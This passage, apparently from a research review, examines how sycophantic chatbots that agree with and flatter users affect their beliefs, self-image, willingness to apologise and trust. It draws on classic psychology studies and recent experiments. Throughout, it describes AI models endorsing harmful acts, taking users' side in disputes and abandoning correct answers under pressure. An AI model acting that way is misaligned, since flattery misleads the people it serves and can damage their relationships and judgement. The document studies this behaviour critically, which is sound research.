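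The gap could also come from a penalty for disagreement rather than a reward for agreement, since every source in the experiment was clearly on one side or the other. Bonomi (2024), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, found evidence of such a penalty. Adding a social policy to a political message made people who opposed the policy more likely to reject the message's economic content, but didn't make people who supported the policy more favourable to that content. If people respond to chatbots the same way, a chatbot may gain little extra trust on other subjects by agreeing with them, but would lose some by disagreeing. Bonomi studied opinions about policy rather than judgements of skill, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

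### Flattery that people see through

In the experiments above, the source agreed with people without praising them. *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested praise from a computer on 41 people working with it on a task. One group received generic feedback, another received praise presented as sincere, and a third received praise they knew was unrelated to what they had done. Both praised groups felt better, thought they had performed better, and liked the computer more than the generic-feedback group did.

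The people in the third group had no reason to treat the computer as an authority on their performance, yet they rated that performance more highly. So praise may change what people think of themselves even if they haven't decided that its source is knowledgeable. Fogg and Nass found similar responses to sincere and empty praise, but with about 14 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

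Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied flattery with an obvious motive by showing people a department store leaflet that complimented readers on their fashion sense. People who had five seconds to answer each question rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity much more favourably than people who could take their time, according to the researchers' university, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010). Chan and Sengupta argue that flattery produces an immediate good feeling, which people correct for but don't erase when they stop to think.

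In another experiment, people chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that hadn't flattered them. The flattering store's coupon was chosen by 54% of those who decided immediately and 80% of those who came back three days later. As in Hovland and Weiss's experiment, people's reservations about the source seem to have faded before its influence on them did. Criticism of the store's prices and limited range lowered people's considered opinions of it but didn't weaken their quick, favourable reaction.

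Mood and self-esteem also influenced how much the flattery affected people. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that people were less affected if they had first written about a trait they valued in themselves, and more affected if they had written about something they wanted to change. Someone who consults a chatbot after a humiliating quarrel may therefore be more open to compliments than on a good day.

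Chan and Sengupta measured how people felt about a shop, however, not whether they came to believe that they dressed well. Their results give a reason to expect users to return to a flattering chatbot they claim not to take seriously, but don't show whether those users also believe what it tells them.

### The wish to have one's self-image confirmed

Endorsing a person's view of themselves can mean agreeing with something unflattering. If someone says "I'm hopeless with people", a reply that agrees endorses their view, but the flattering reply would be to disagree. The psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory holds that people want others to confirm their firmly held views of themselves, even unfavourable ones, because stable self-views make the world more predictable.

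In *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987) recruited students who scored in the top or bottom fifth on a measure of social confidence. Each student read a speech aloud while an evaluator supposedly watched through a soundproof one-way mirror. Five minutes later, the student received a handwritten assessment, which the researchers had prepared in advance. It described the student as either socially confident or uncomfortable and anxious around strangers.

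The students then rated the evaluator's competence on a scale from 4 to 36. Confident students gave an average of 26.3 to an evaluator who called them confident and 12.1 to one who called them anxious. Unconfident students gave a higher average rating to an evaluator who called them anxious (22.5) than to one who called them confident (18.2). Ratings of the assessment's accuracy followed the same pattern. Favourable assessments improved the mood of both groups, so unconfident students felt worse after reading criticism even though they found the critic more competent.

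Of the older studies, this one most directly shows people crediting a stranger with competence for endorsing an identity claim. It also suggests that the effect is largest when the endorsement is flattering. For confident students, praise also confirmed their view of themselves, and the gap was 14 points. For unconfident students, praise contradicted their view of themselves, and the gap was only four points in favor of confirmation. A chatbot offers both praise and confirmation when it tells a man who already considers himself a gifted physicist that he is one.

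The students may have been reasoning well. If a student knows she is nervous with strangers and an evaluator spots this through a soundproof mirror, she has some evidence that the evaluator is perceptive. The experiment can't separate that inference from a desire to keep her self-image stable. It also concerned a trait the students had lived with for years, whereas the woman who half suspects she has ADHD is still making up her mind. Self-verification theory predicts less about views that a person doesn't yet hold firmly.

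Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, pooled studies that had tested the wish for praise against the wish to have one's view of oneself confirmed. They found good evidence for both motives and little evidence that the wish for praise generally overrides the other. People stopped seeking unflattering confirmation when it might lead to rejection, but preferred it in relationships where they felt secure, such as many marriages. A chatbot won't leave users because of their faults, so if the theory carries over, people should be unusually willing to let one confirm the worst things they believe about themselves.

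Depressed people may be especially likely to look for confirmation of how they see themselves. In *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression* (Giesler, Josephs and Swann, 1996), 82% of the depressed participants chose to receive unfavourable rather than favourable feedback about themselves. A developer who checks only for compliments would miss sycophancy in a chatbot that pleases a depressed user by agreeing that she is a failure.

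### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

People can also find a description of themselves convincing because it fits nearly everybody. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated this on 39 of his students in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). The students filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, hopes and ideal person, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were otherwise identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements in them from an astrology book sold at newsstands. One said the reader had "a great deal of unused capacity", and another said the reader was self-critical.

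The students gave the sketch an average of 4.3 out of 5 for revealing their basic characteristics. Dickson and Kelly's *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* also reports this result in its review of later studies. On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. Thirty-four of the 39 agreed that they were independent thinkers who didn't accept what others said without satisfactory proof.

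Forer was more concerned by what the students concluded about the test. All but one gave the questionnaire 4 or 5 out of 5 as a way of revealing personality. Students who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch more highly, but not the questionnaire. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch 2, yet gave the questionnaire 4. Forer concluded that once a description fits well enough, people accept all of it and then uncritically extend their approval to the instrument that produced it.

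Another possible explanation is that the students thought well of the questionnaire before they saw any results, because their own lecturer had invented it and discussed it in class, and they had asked to take it. That would also explain why their opinion of it didn't depend on how many statements fitted. Forer had no comparison group with an unknown test or a badly fitting sketch, and almost every rating was 4 or 5, which left little variation to explain. The experiment therefore shows that the evidence didn't justify the students' approval, but not whether that approval came from the fit or from the lecturer's reputation.

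A chatbot's description of a user can be detailed and still convincing because the user supplied the details, whereas Forer's sketch fitted because it was vague. Augustin and colleagues describe how chatbots tailor both their wording and their ideas to a user's history and beliefs, while a website shows everyone the same page. This tailoring makes the error harder to discover. Forer's students realised what had happened as soon as he read out the first statement and every hand went up. Two chatbot users who compared their replies would find them different, and might take this as proof that each reply was a real insight.

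People also believe generic predictions attributed to AI. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people fictitious predictions about their behaviour, attributed to AI, astrology or a personality assessment. Participants found the AI predictions highly believable although they had seen no evidence that the system worked. Those who believed the AI also tended to believe the horoscope and the personality assessment, and people with more paranormal beliefs found the AI more convincing.

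People who believed in astrology also tended to believe the AI's predictions, which seeing machines as objective wouldn't obviously explain. Much of their belief in the AI may come from a general readiness to accept claims about themselves from any system. AI's reputation probably mattered too, since people with a positive attitude to AI also believed its predictions more. These are correlations, so we can't tell from them how much each factor contributed.

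### When people follow a machine and when they don't

Engineers were already worried about people trusting machines too much when the machines were cockpit instruments. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch a set of gauges in a simulated flying task. Some students also had a computer that warned them of problems and recommended actions. It was usually right but sometimes failed to warn them. When it did, students with the computer missed 41% of the problems, while students without it missed 3%. When the computer recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges, which they knew were accurate, contradicted it.

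Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine didn't flag it, from errors of commission, in which people do something wrong because the machine recommended it. A common explanation is the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are more objective and accurate than people, which the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar named in 2008. The heuristic is often sensible; a calculator, for example, is better than most people at long division.

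Later experiments on forecasts seemed to conflict. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. People forgave the human's mistakes more readily than the model's. But *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received an estimate. They moved about 45% of the way towards the estimate if they believed an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they believed other people had.

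The two results conflict less than their titles suggest, because Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had seen the model make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants had seen none. Logg and colleagues also found that appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did.

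On this account, a chatbot that endorses people's beliefs should rarely provoke aversion, because users who judge it by those beliefs never see it make a mistake. If a chatbot contradicted the woman with the lost keys, she would think it had made a mistake, and she might then trust it less than she would trust a friend who had said the same thing. But this prediction combines two findings about numerical forecasts, and people may react differently to a conversation than to a formula.

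### Long explanations and visible reasoning

The older machines gave an alarm or a number, while language models also give reasons. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident that a model's answers were correct, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

Many chatbots now also display some of the text that a model generates before its answer, known as its chain of thought. Generating this text often helps the model work through a problem, but the text isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues point out that users often see only a summary written by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing". They argue that phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble a person thinking carefully, which makes the model seem capable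 of judgement. Because people already believe that machines are objective, that judgement then seems better than their own.

Suppose the chatbot's visible reasoning mentions poor sleep and anxiety before it settles on ADHD. The woman may conclude that it has ruled out those alternatives, when it has only mentioned them. Without the reasoning, she might have taken the same "yes" for politeness. Visible reasoning could make an endorsement look like the result of an investigation, even if the model would have agreed with her anyway.

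Lack and colleagues support their argument mainly with research on medical decisions. In one experiment they describe, explanations of skin diagnoses, some written by language models, led lay people to rely too heavily on the AI. Experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. In another study, some clinicians who saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts responded that "the model must know something I don't". Lack and colleagues interpret this as pre-emption, in which clinicians defer to the machine instead of weighing the evidence themselves.

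These studies show that explanations can increase reliance without helping people to tell good advice from bad. They don't isolate the effect of a visible chain of thought. Lack and colleagues say that evidence about deference in everyday use is still largely anecdotal. The difference between doctors and lay people suggests that expertise protects people from bad advice. If that holds for identity claims, users should recognize bad advice about how a meeting feels to them more easily than bad advice about whether that feeling is a symptom.

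### When there is nothing to override

Automation bias is a poor description of what happens when a chatbot agrees with someone. Skitka and colleagues could count errors of commission because the computer recommended one action and the gauges supported another, so a student who obeyed the computer had clearly set other evidence aside. When a chatbot agrees with the woman about her ADHD, its reply matches her own judgement. If she acts on the belief, an observer can't tell whether she relied on the chatbot or on herself. Logg and colleagues' measure has the same limitation, because it records how far people move towards an estimate that differs from their own.

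Studies of endorsement also find little sign that advice must come from a machine to influence people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) told some participants that flattering advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. According to The Decoder, the AI label did not protect people from the advice's influence. If the machine heuristic explained most of that influence, the label should have made the advice noticeably more persuasive.

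Errors of omission carry over better to chatbots. The students with the computer missed problems because they took its silence to mean that all was well. A user might treat a chatbot's failure to object in the same way and drop a check she would otherwise have made, such as asking her sister what she was like as a child or booking an assessment. The comparison holds only if she expects the chatbot to object when she is wrong. The students had good reason to expect a warning, because the computer was designed to give one and usually did. A user who thinks of the chatbot as an encouraging friend has no such expectation, and might enjoy its agreement and book the assessment anyway. Researchers could test this by offering people a free second opinion after the chatbot's reply and counting how many accept it.

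## Experiments with chatbots that endorse the user

Since 2024, researchers have run experiments in which people use a chatbot that agrees with them. In most of these, the researchers give one copy of a model a hidden instruction, called a system prompt, to support whatever the user thinks, and give a second copy a different instruction. They randomly assign each participant to one of the two chatbots, let them talk for a few minutes, and then ask how sure they are of their view and what they thought of the chatbot. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the chatbots. But it could arise because the agreeable chatbot made people surer or because the other one made them less sure.

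### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. The chatbot was told to validate one group's views and to question another's. A third group used GPT-4o without special instructions. A fourth served as a control and talked to it about owning dogs and cats, which should not change opinions on guns.

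The effects were small. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme (further from the middle of the scale) and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme than in the group that talked about pets. Rathje and colleagues had expected ordinary GPT-4o to make opinions more extreme as well, but it had no significant effect.

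In the second experiment, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with the newer GPT-5. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested why agreement changes opinions. Some of the agreeing chatbots supplied facts that supported the user, and others only told users that their view was sound. The disagreeing chatbots also either supplied facts or only disagreed. Among people who received facts, those whose chatbot agreed with them ended up with more extreme opinions than those whose chatbot disagreed. Rathje and colleagues found no such difference among people who received no facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

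This is evidence against the idea that people treat a chatbot's agreement as an expert's verdict. If they did, "you're right" should have strengthened their opinions even without supporting facts. The result also fits Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, where the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise. Two things limit the conclusion. Most adults have already heard many people agree and disagree with them about abortion, so one more opinion should count for little, whereas the woman who half suspects she has ADHD may never have heard anyone's opinion on it. Facts also persuade only people who believe them, so a user who accepts a chatbot's statistics about gun deaths without checking them is trusting the chatbot, even if its approval doesn't influence her.

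A smaller experiment, reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), found less change in people's views. Two hundred people discussed three milder questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence. The "soft" sycophant was supportive but could gently disagree, and the "hard" sycophant put agreement ahead of accuracy.

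People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, and their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Neither result differed significantly between versions. The objective version seemed to make some people less confident. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with it and 3.6% of those with the ordinary model, but the difference narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested (p = 0.056). With about 50 people using each version, the experiment could easily have missed effects as small as those Rathje and colleagues found.

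### Quarrels with other people

Larger effects appeared when people asked about their own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues first measured how often chatbots approve of what users have done. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Forum readers had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

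The study's best-known figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did, is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the advice questions, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models did so roughly 87% of the time, about 48 points more and over twice as often. These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which for a typical model left 885 of the 3,027 questions.

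Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

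People whose chatbot supported them rated themselves more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

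Supportive replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which resembles the one-sided facts in the political experiments. Someone who hears only about her own reasons for missing a wedding has less reason to feel sorry, whether or not she thinks the chatbot is a good judge. But Cheng and colleagues found this difference in an exploratory analysis and did not separately vary whether a reply mentioned the other person.

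### What the other chatbot was doing

The chatbot in these experiments criticized the comparison group rather than merely withholding praise. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, quotes the instructions from one experiment, which told the chatbot to reply as someone who found the user's actions "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments therefore compared a chatbot that supports people with one that condemns them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group.

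The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the comparison with criticism. The percentage increases that Cheng and colleagues report imply that people who received support rated themselves between about 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 on average in all three experiments, while people who received criticism averaged about 3.3 and 3.6 in the imagined disputes and 4.2 in the real ones. The effect was smaller in real disputes mainly because people were surer of themselves after criticism there, perhaps because they knew their own side of the story better than a stranger's. It is not known how either group would have rated themselves without any reply.

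The measured effect of a supportive chatbot depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that in a hypothetical experiment people rate themselves 4.8 out of 7 before a conversation, 5.2 after a supportive one, 5.0 after a neutral one and 4.2 after a critical one. The effect of support is then 1.0 point compared with criticism, which helps a developer choose between those two designs. It is 0.4 points compared with the rating before the conversation, which shows whether the chatbot changed people at all, and 0.2 points compared with the neutral conversation, which isolates what the support added.

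*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Cheng and another member of Cheng's team also worked on the paper, which reports five studies with 3,075 people. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The model tended to affirm users even without an instruction to agree, so the researchers passed each of the neutral chatbot's replies through it a second time to remove any approving language. Two of the studies also included a challenging chatbot that pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning.

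Their longest study randomly assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be making a mistake, so that approval could do harm. After their conversations, users of the affirming chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. In another experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with an affirming chatbot did not make people blame the other party in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot did.

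| Experiment | Comparison for the agreeing chatbot | Difference in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues, gun control | A chat about pets | Opinions 2.68 points more extreme, certainty 4.04 points higher |
| Cheng and colleagues, real conflicts | A critical chatbot | 1.04 points more "in the right" on a 7-point scale |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks of advice | A challenging chatbot | More certain |
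| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks of advice | A neutral chatbot | No significant difference in certainty |
| Naveed and Fain, policy questions | The ordinary model | No significant difference in how often opinions changed |

The results suggest that a good part of the large effect on people's sense of being right came from the critical chatbot lowering that sense. They don't show that support is harmless, because people may also take a neutral reply as an endorsement. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often read supposedly neutral replies as implicit approval. If a man says he has stopped speaking to his brother and the chatbot responds with tips for getting through the next family dinner, he may reasonably take the tips as a sign that he did nothing wrong. A comparison with neutral replies would then understate the effect of approval. The additional experiment by Ibrahim and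 colleagues also asked about blame and perspective-taking, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they themselves were in the right.

Tappin argues that to find out whether chatbots do harm, we should compare them with whatever people would have used instead. Few people would have consulted a hostile chatbot, or the Reddit users and advice columnists who supplied the human answers in Cheng and colleagues' study. Many would have called a friend, and friends also tend to take their side. Tappin suggests that a sympathetic spouse might even be more sycophantic than a chatbot. No experiment described here compared chatbots with friends or spouses, so an agreeable chatbot may leave people no more self-righteous than their friends would.

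### Effects on self-image

Rathje and colleagues found that after brief conversations about politics, people who had used a chatbot that agreed with them were more inclined to rate themselves above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. They had discussed subjects such as gun control, not their own abilities. One explanation is that they saw the chatbot as an informed adviser and took its agreement as a sign that they were good at thinking about such subjects. Another is that the pleasant conversations put them in a good mood, and people in a good mood rate themselves more highly.

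The three-week study gives some reason to think this effect fades. Ibrahim and colleagues measured self-image before the first conversation and after the last. How highly people rated themselves relative to the average person did not rise significantly more with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. The difference was slightly larger when people compared themselves with specific people in their lives (0.11 standard deviations), but it was not statistically significant either. The affirming chatbot also had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, or people's readiness to accept that they might be wrong.

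In another of the five studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with an affirming or a neutral chatbot. They rated the affirming one 0.73 standard deviations higher for recognising their strengths and 0.39 higher for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next. In the three-week study, however, people were no more certain of their own views with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one. Users may therefore credit an affirming chatbot with making them more confident when a neutral one would have left them just as sure.

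Questions about being above average would miss many identity claims. If the woman with the lost keys became convinced that she had ADHD, she might rate her intelligence and empathy the same as before, or lower. Cheng and colleagues' question about being in the right is closer to an identity claim, but it concerns one episode, and someone can decide that she handled an argument well without changing her idea of who she is. None of these experiments measured how firmly people believed in a possible diagnosis, talent or religious calling after bringing it to a chatbot.

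### When agreement raises trust and when it lowers it

Carro's *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), the earliest of these experiments, had people use a language model and then choose whether to keep using it. Those given a sycophantic version reported less trust in it and relied on it less than those given the standard version. Cheng and colleagues later found the opposite. People who received support rated the AI 6–8% higher for competence and 6–9% higher for integrity than people who received criticism, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

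The contrast arises partly because Carro compared sycophancy with a standard model, which was presumably already polite and often agreeable, while Cheng and colleagues compared support with condemnation. Sun and Wang (2025) showed in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* that the way a chatbot expresses agreement also matters. In their study, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. Half the chatbots complimented the user and half kept a neutral tone. Within each half, some chatbots moved towards the user's opinion during the conversation and others kept their original position. For example, if a user said she distrusted the technology, an adapting chatbot that had begun by praising self-driving cars might play down its earlier arguments.

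The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) reports that when a chatbot moved towards the user's opinion, people trusted it less and found it less authentic if it also paid compliments, but trusted it more and found it more authentic if its tone was neutral. People became sceptical when compliments accompanied the change of position, but noticed the change much less without them.

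The formal models help explain this, since a user who suspects flattery should trust a chatbot less when it agrees with her. Compliments may make her suspicious, but if the chatbot's tone is neutral, she may think her arguments have persuaded an impartial listener. A chatbot that agrees with a user may therefore gain the most authority when it avoids obvious flattery. Few people care much about self-driving cars, though, and they might be less suspicious of compliments about something that matters to them.

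In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) tested finer degrees of support. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to help write five kinds of reply to a series of conflicts.

| Reply | What it does |
|---|---|
| Critical | Questions the user's view |
| Neutral | Takes no side |
| Affirmative | Gives limited, polite support |
| Sycophantic | Praises the user and takes their side |
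| Hyper-sycophantic | Glorifies the user and endorses everything |

About 500 people rated replies to personal conflicts for trustworthiness, competence and warmth, and another 500 rated replies to conflicts at work. Neutral or affirmative replies rated highest for trustworthiness and competence, above both the critical reply and the two sycophantic ones. The drop for sycophantic replies was clearest in conflicts at work. Warmth generally peaked at the affirmative reply, but in personal conflicts about relationships it rose again for the most extravagant reply, perhaps because someone in a painful quarrel may take even excessive support as kindness.

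Cheng and colleagues compared only supportive and critical replies, so their experiment couldn't detect a peak in trust between the two. If there was one, a mildly supportive reply could have earned more trust than either. However, Yu and Rau's participants read prepared answers to other people's conflicts, where flattery is easier to spot than in a conversation about one's own life.

Naveed and Fain's participants had real conversations, and their trust did not fall as sycophancy increased. On a five-point scale, they gave the ordinary model an average trust rating of 4.26 and the objective version 3.73. They also rated the objective version lower than each of the other three for respect and satisfaction, but rated neither sycophantic version significantly differently from the ordinary model on any of these measures. One likely reason is that the ordinary model was already quite sycophantic.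 On a set of questions about language research, it gave the answer the user favoured 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version, where 50% would mean no leaning either way.

People placed less trust in the objective version even though it best withstood pressure to give wrong answers, a mismatch Naveed and Fain call an accuracy-approval gap. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for an incorrect answer to factual questions, the objective version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the hard sycophant 8.7%. Participants never saw these tests, so they did not knowingly choose a less accurate adviser. They may also have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both tone and content.

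In these studies, disagreeing with people lowered their opinion of a chatbot more consistently than extra agreement raised it. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three chatbots that took part in online discussions. Average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the participant's view and 4.56 for one that opposed it. Participants trusted the opposing chatbot significantly less than each of the others, but they did not trust the reinforcing one more than the balanced one. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people saw disagreeing chatbots as highly biased and agreeing ones as unbiased, although both had been instructed to take a side.

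### Tone, labels and perceived objectivity

If trust made people believe a supportive reply, anything that raised trust should also have made the reply more persuasive. Cheng and colleagues tested two factors that might raise trust in their experiments with imagined disputes. In one experiment, 804 people read replies that were either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The style had no significant effect on how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Support raised the adviser's perceived integrity slightly less when the tone was warm. That difference was barely significant, but it agrees with Sun and Wang's finding that agreement earns more trust without a friendly manner.

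The other experiment, with 801 people, was the test of AI and human labels mentioned earlier. An AI wrote every reply, whatever its label, in the machine-like style. People who thought a person had written the reply trusted it more and rated it as better advice. The human label raised perceived integrity by 1.09 points, while supportive replies raised it by 0.68 compared with critical ones. The label did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right, or how supportive replies affected them.

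This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a chatbot can change how someone sees her own behaviour even if she does not trust it very much. Cheng and colleagues drew attention to the source but did not test the effect of telling people that it might be flattering them. An "AI" label may also have mixed effects if it makes an adviser seem less caring but more impartial.

In the same experiment, the adviser's perceived objectivity seemed to matter. For each additional point of perceived objectivity, the gap between the effects of support and criticism was 0.72 points wider for feeling in the right and 0.52 points wider for willingness to make amends. Participants often described supportive chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest" even when the chatbots had only repeated the participants' own views. The wider gap fits the idea of epistemic authority well, because people have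 good reason to give more weight to the verdict of an adviser they believe has no stake in a quarrel.

But people can only have judged the adviser's objectivity after reading its reply, and the researchers did not randomly assign who saw it as objective. A reply that convinced someone would naturally seem more objective. To test whether seeming objective makes a reply more convincing, an experimenter could persuade a random half of the participants that the adviser was impartial before they read anything.

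The evidence is mixed on whether people's general attitudes to AI change how strongly its support affects them. In the experiment on tone, supportive replies had a stronger effect on people with positive attitudes to AI, as one would expect if AI's reputation gave its approval more weight. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, trusting AI advice beforehand made no difference to the effects on any of the main measures. But those measures covered relationships, humility and self-image, so reputation could still matter for beliefs about a particular quarrel.

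### Whether people still ask someone else

An agreeable chatbot could also protect a belief by making people less inclined to discuss it with anyone else. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to describe a personal situation and name the friend, partner or relative they would normally talk to about it. After talking to an affirming chatbot, people felt more strongly that they had discussed the matter enough than those who had talked to a neutral one, by 0.26 standard deviations. They also expected it to take more effort to make the person they had named understand them, by 0.18 standard deviations. Both differences are small, and the researchers measured what people expected rather than whether they later talked to that person.

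Over three weeks, people who used the affirming chatbot spent as much time with other people as those who used the neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with those interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). Everyone still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among people who used the affirming chatbot, who also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice.

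Ibrahim and colleagues examined why the affirming chatbot gained appeal relative to friends and family. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the difference, finding the conversations helpful for 48% and being in a good mood for 34%. Increased certainty did not account for it. The shares add up to more than 100% because the explanations overlap, and they do not prove causation. Still, the results suggest that people went back because they felt understood rather than because the chatbot had made them more certain.

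The last of the five studies supports the same conclusion. In it, 500 people had short conversations with affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots, without being told which was which, and then chose one to continue with. The 54.6% who chose the affirming chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, whereas those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Cheng and colleagues' participants had called supportive chatbots objective, but each had seen only one adviser. Trying all three may have made it easier to tell an agreeable chatbot from an impartial one.

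## Experiments on whether trust carries the effect

If people accept a chatbot's endorsement because they trust the chatbot, lowering their trust should weaken the endorsement's effect. Researchers have tested this by warning people about the chatbot, and by having it give its opinion without arguments. A third kind of experiment compares people who consulted a sycophantic chatbot with people who consulted nobody, to measure how much influence the chatbot has.

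### Warnings about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. To take part, people had to recognise one of four situations, such as excluding someone, as very similar to something they had experienced. Everyone used the same sycophantic chatbot, which had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. Only the banner above the chat differed:

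- **No banner.**
- **AI label:** the chatbot is AI, not human.
- **Flattery warning:** the chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- **Harm warning:** the flattery warning, plus a statement that such agreement harms people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives each banner's effect in standard deviations, compared with no banner.

| Outcome | AI label | Flattery warning | Harm warning |
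|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
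| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less, but neither reliably changed what they thought of their own behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues note a similar result in Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), where warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

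The formal models predicted this pattern for a user who suspects flattery but can't be sure of it. A banner saying that the chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong leaves her suspicious but unsure.

The experiment is weaker evidence against trust carrying the effect than the paper's title suggests. The two warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 fall in perceived objectivity. Only the fall in objectivity was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the effects on belief and objectivity differ. The researchers had decided in advance to rule out a meaningful benefit only if the data excluded improvements of 0.15 or more. Neither warning's results met that standard for belief about being in the right, and only the harm warning's results met it for willingness to make amends.

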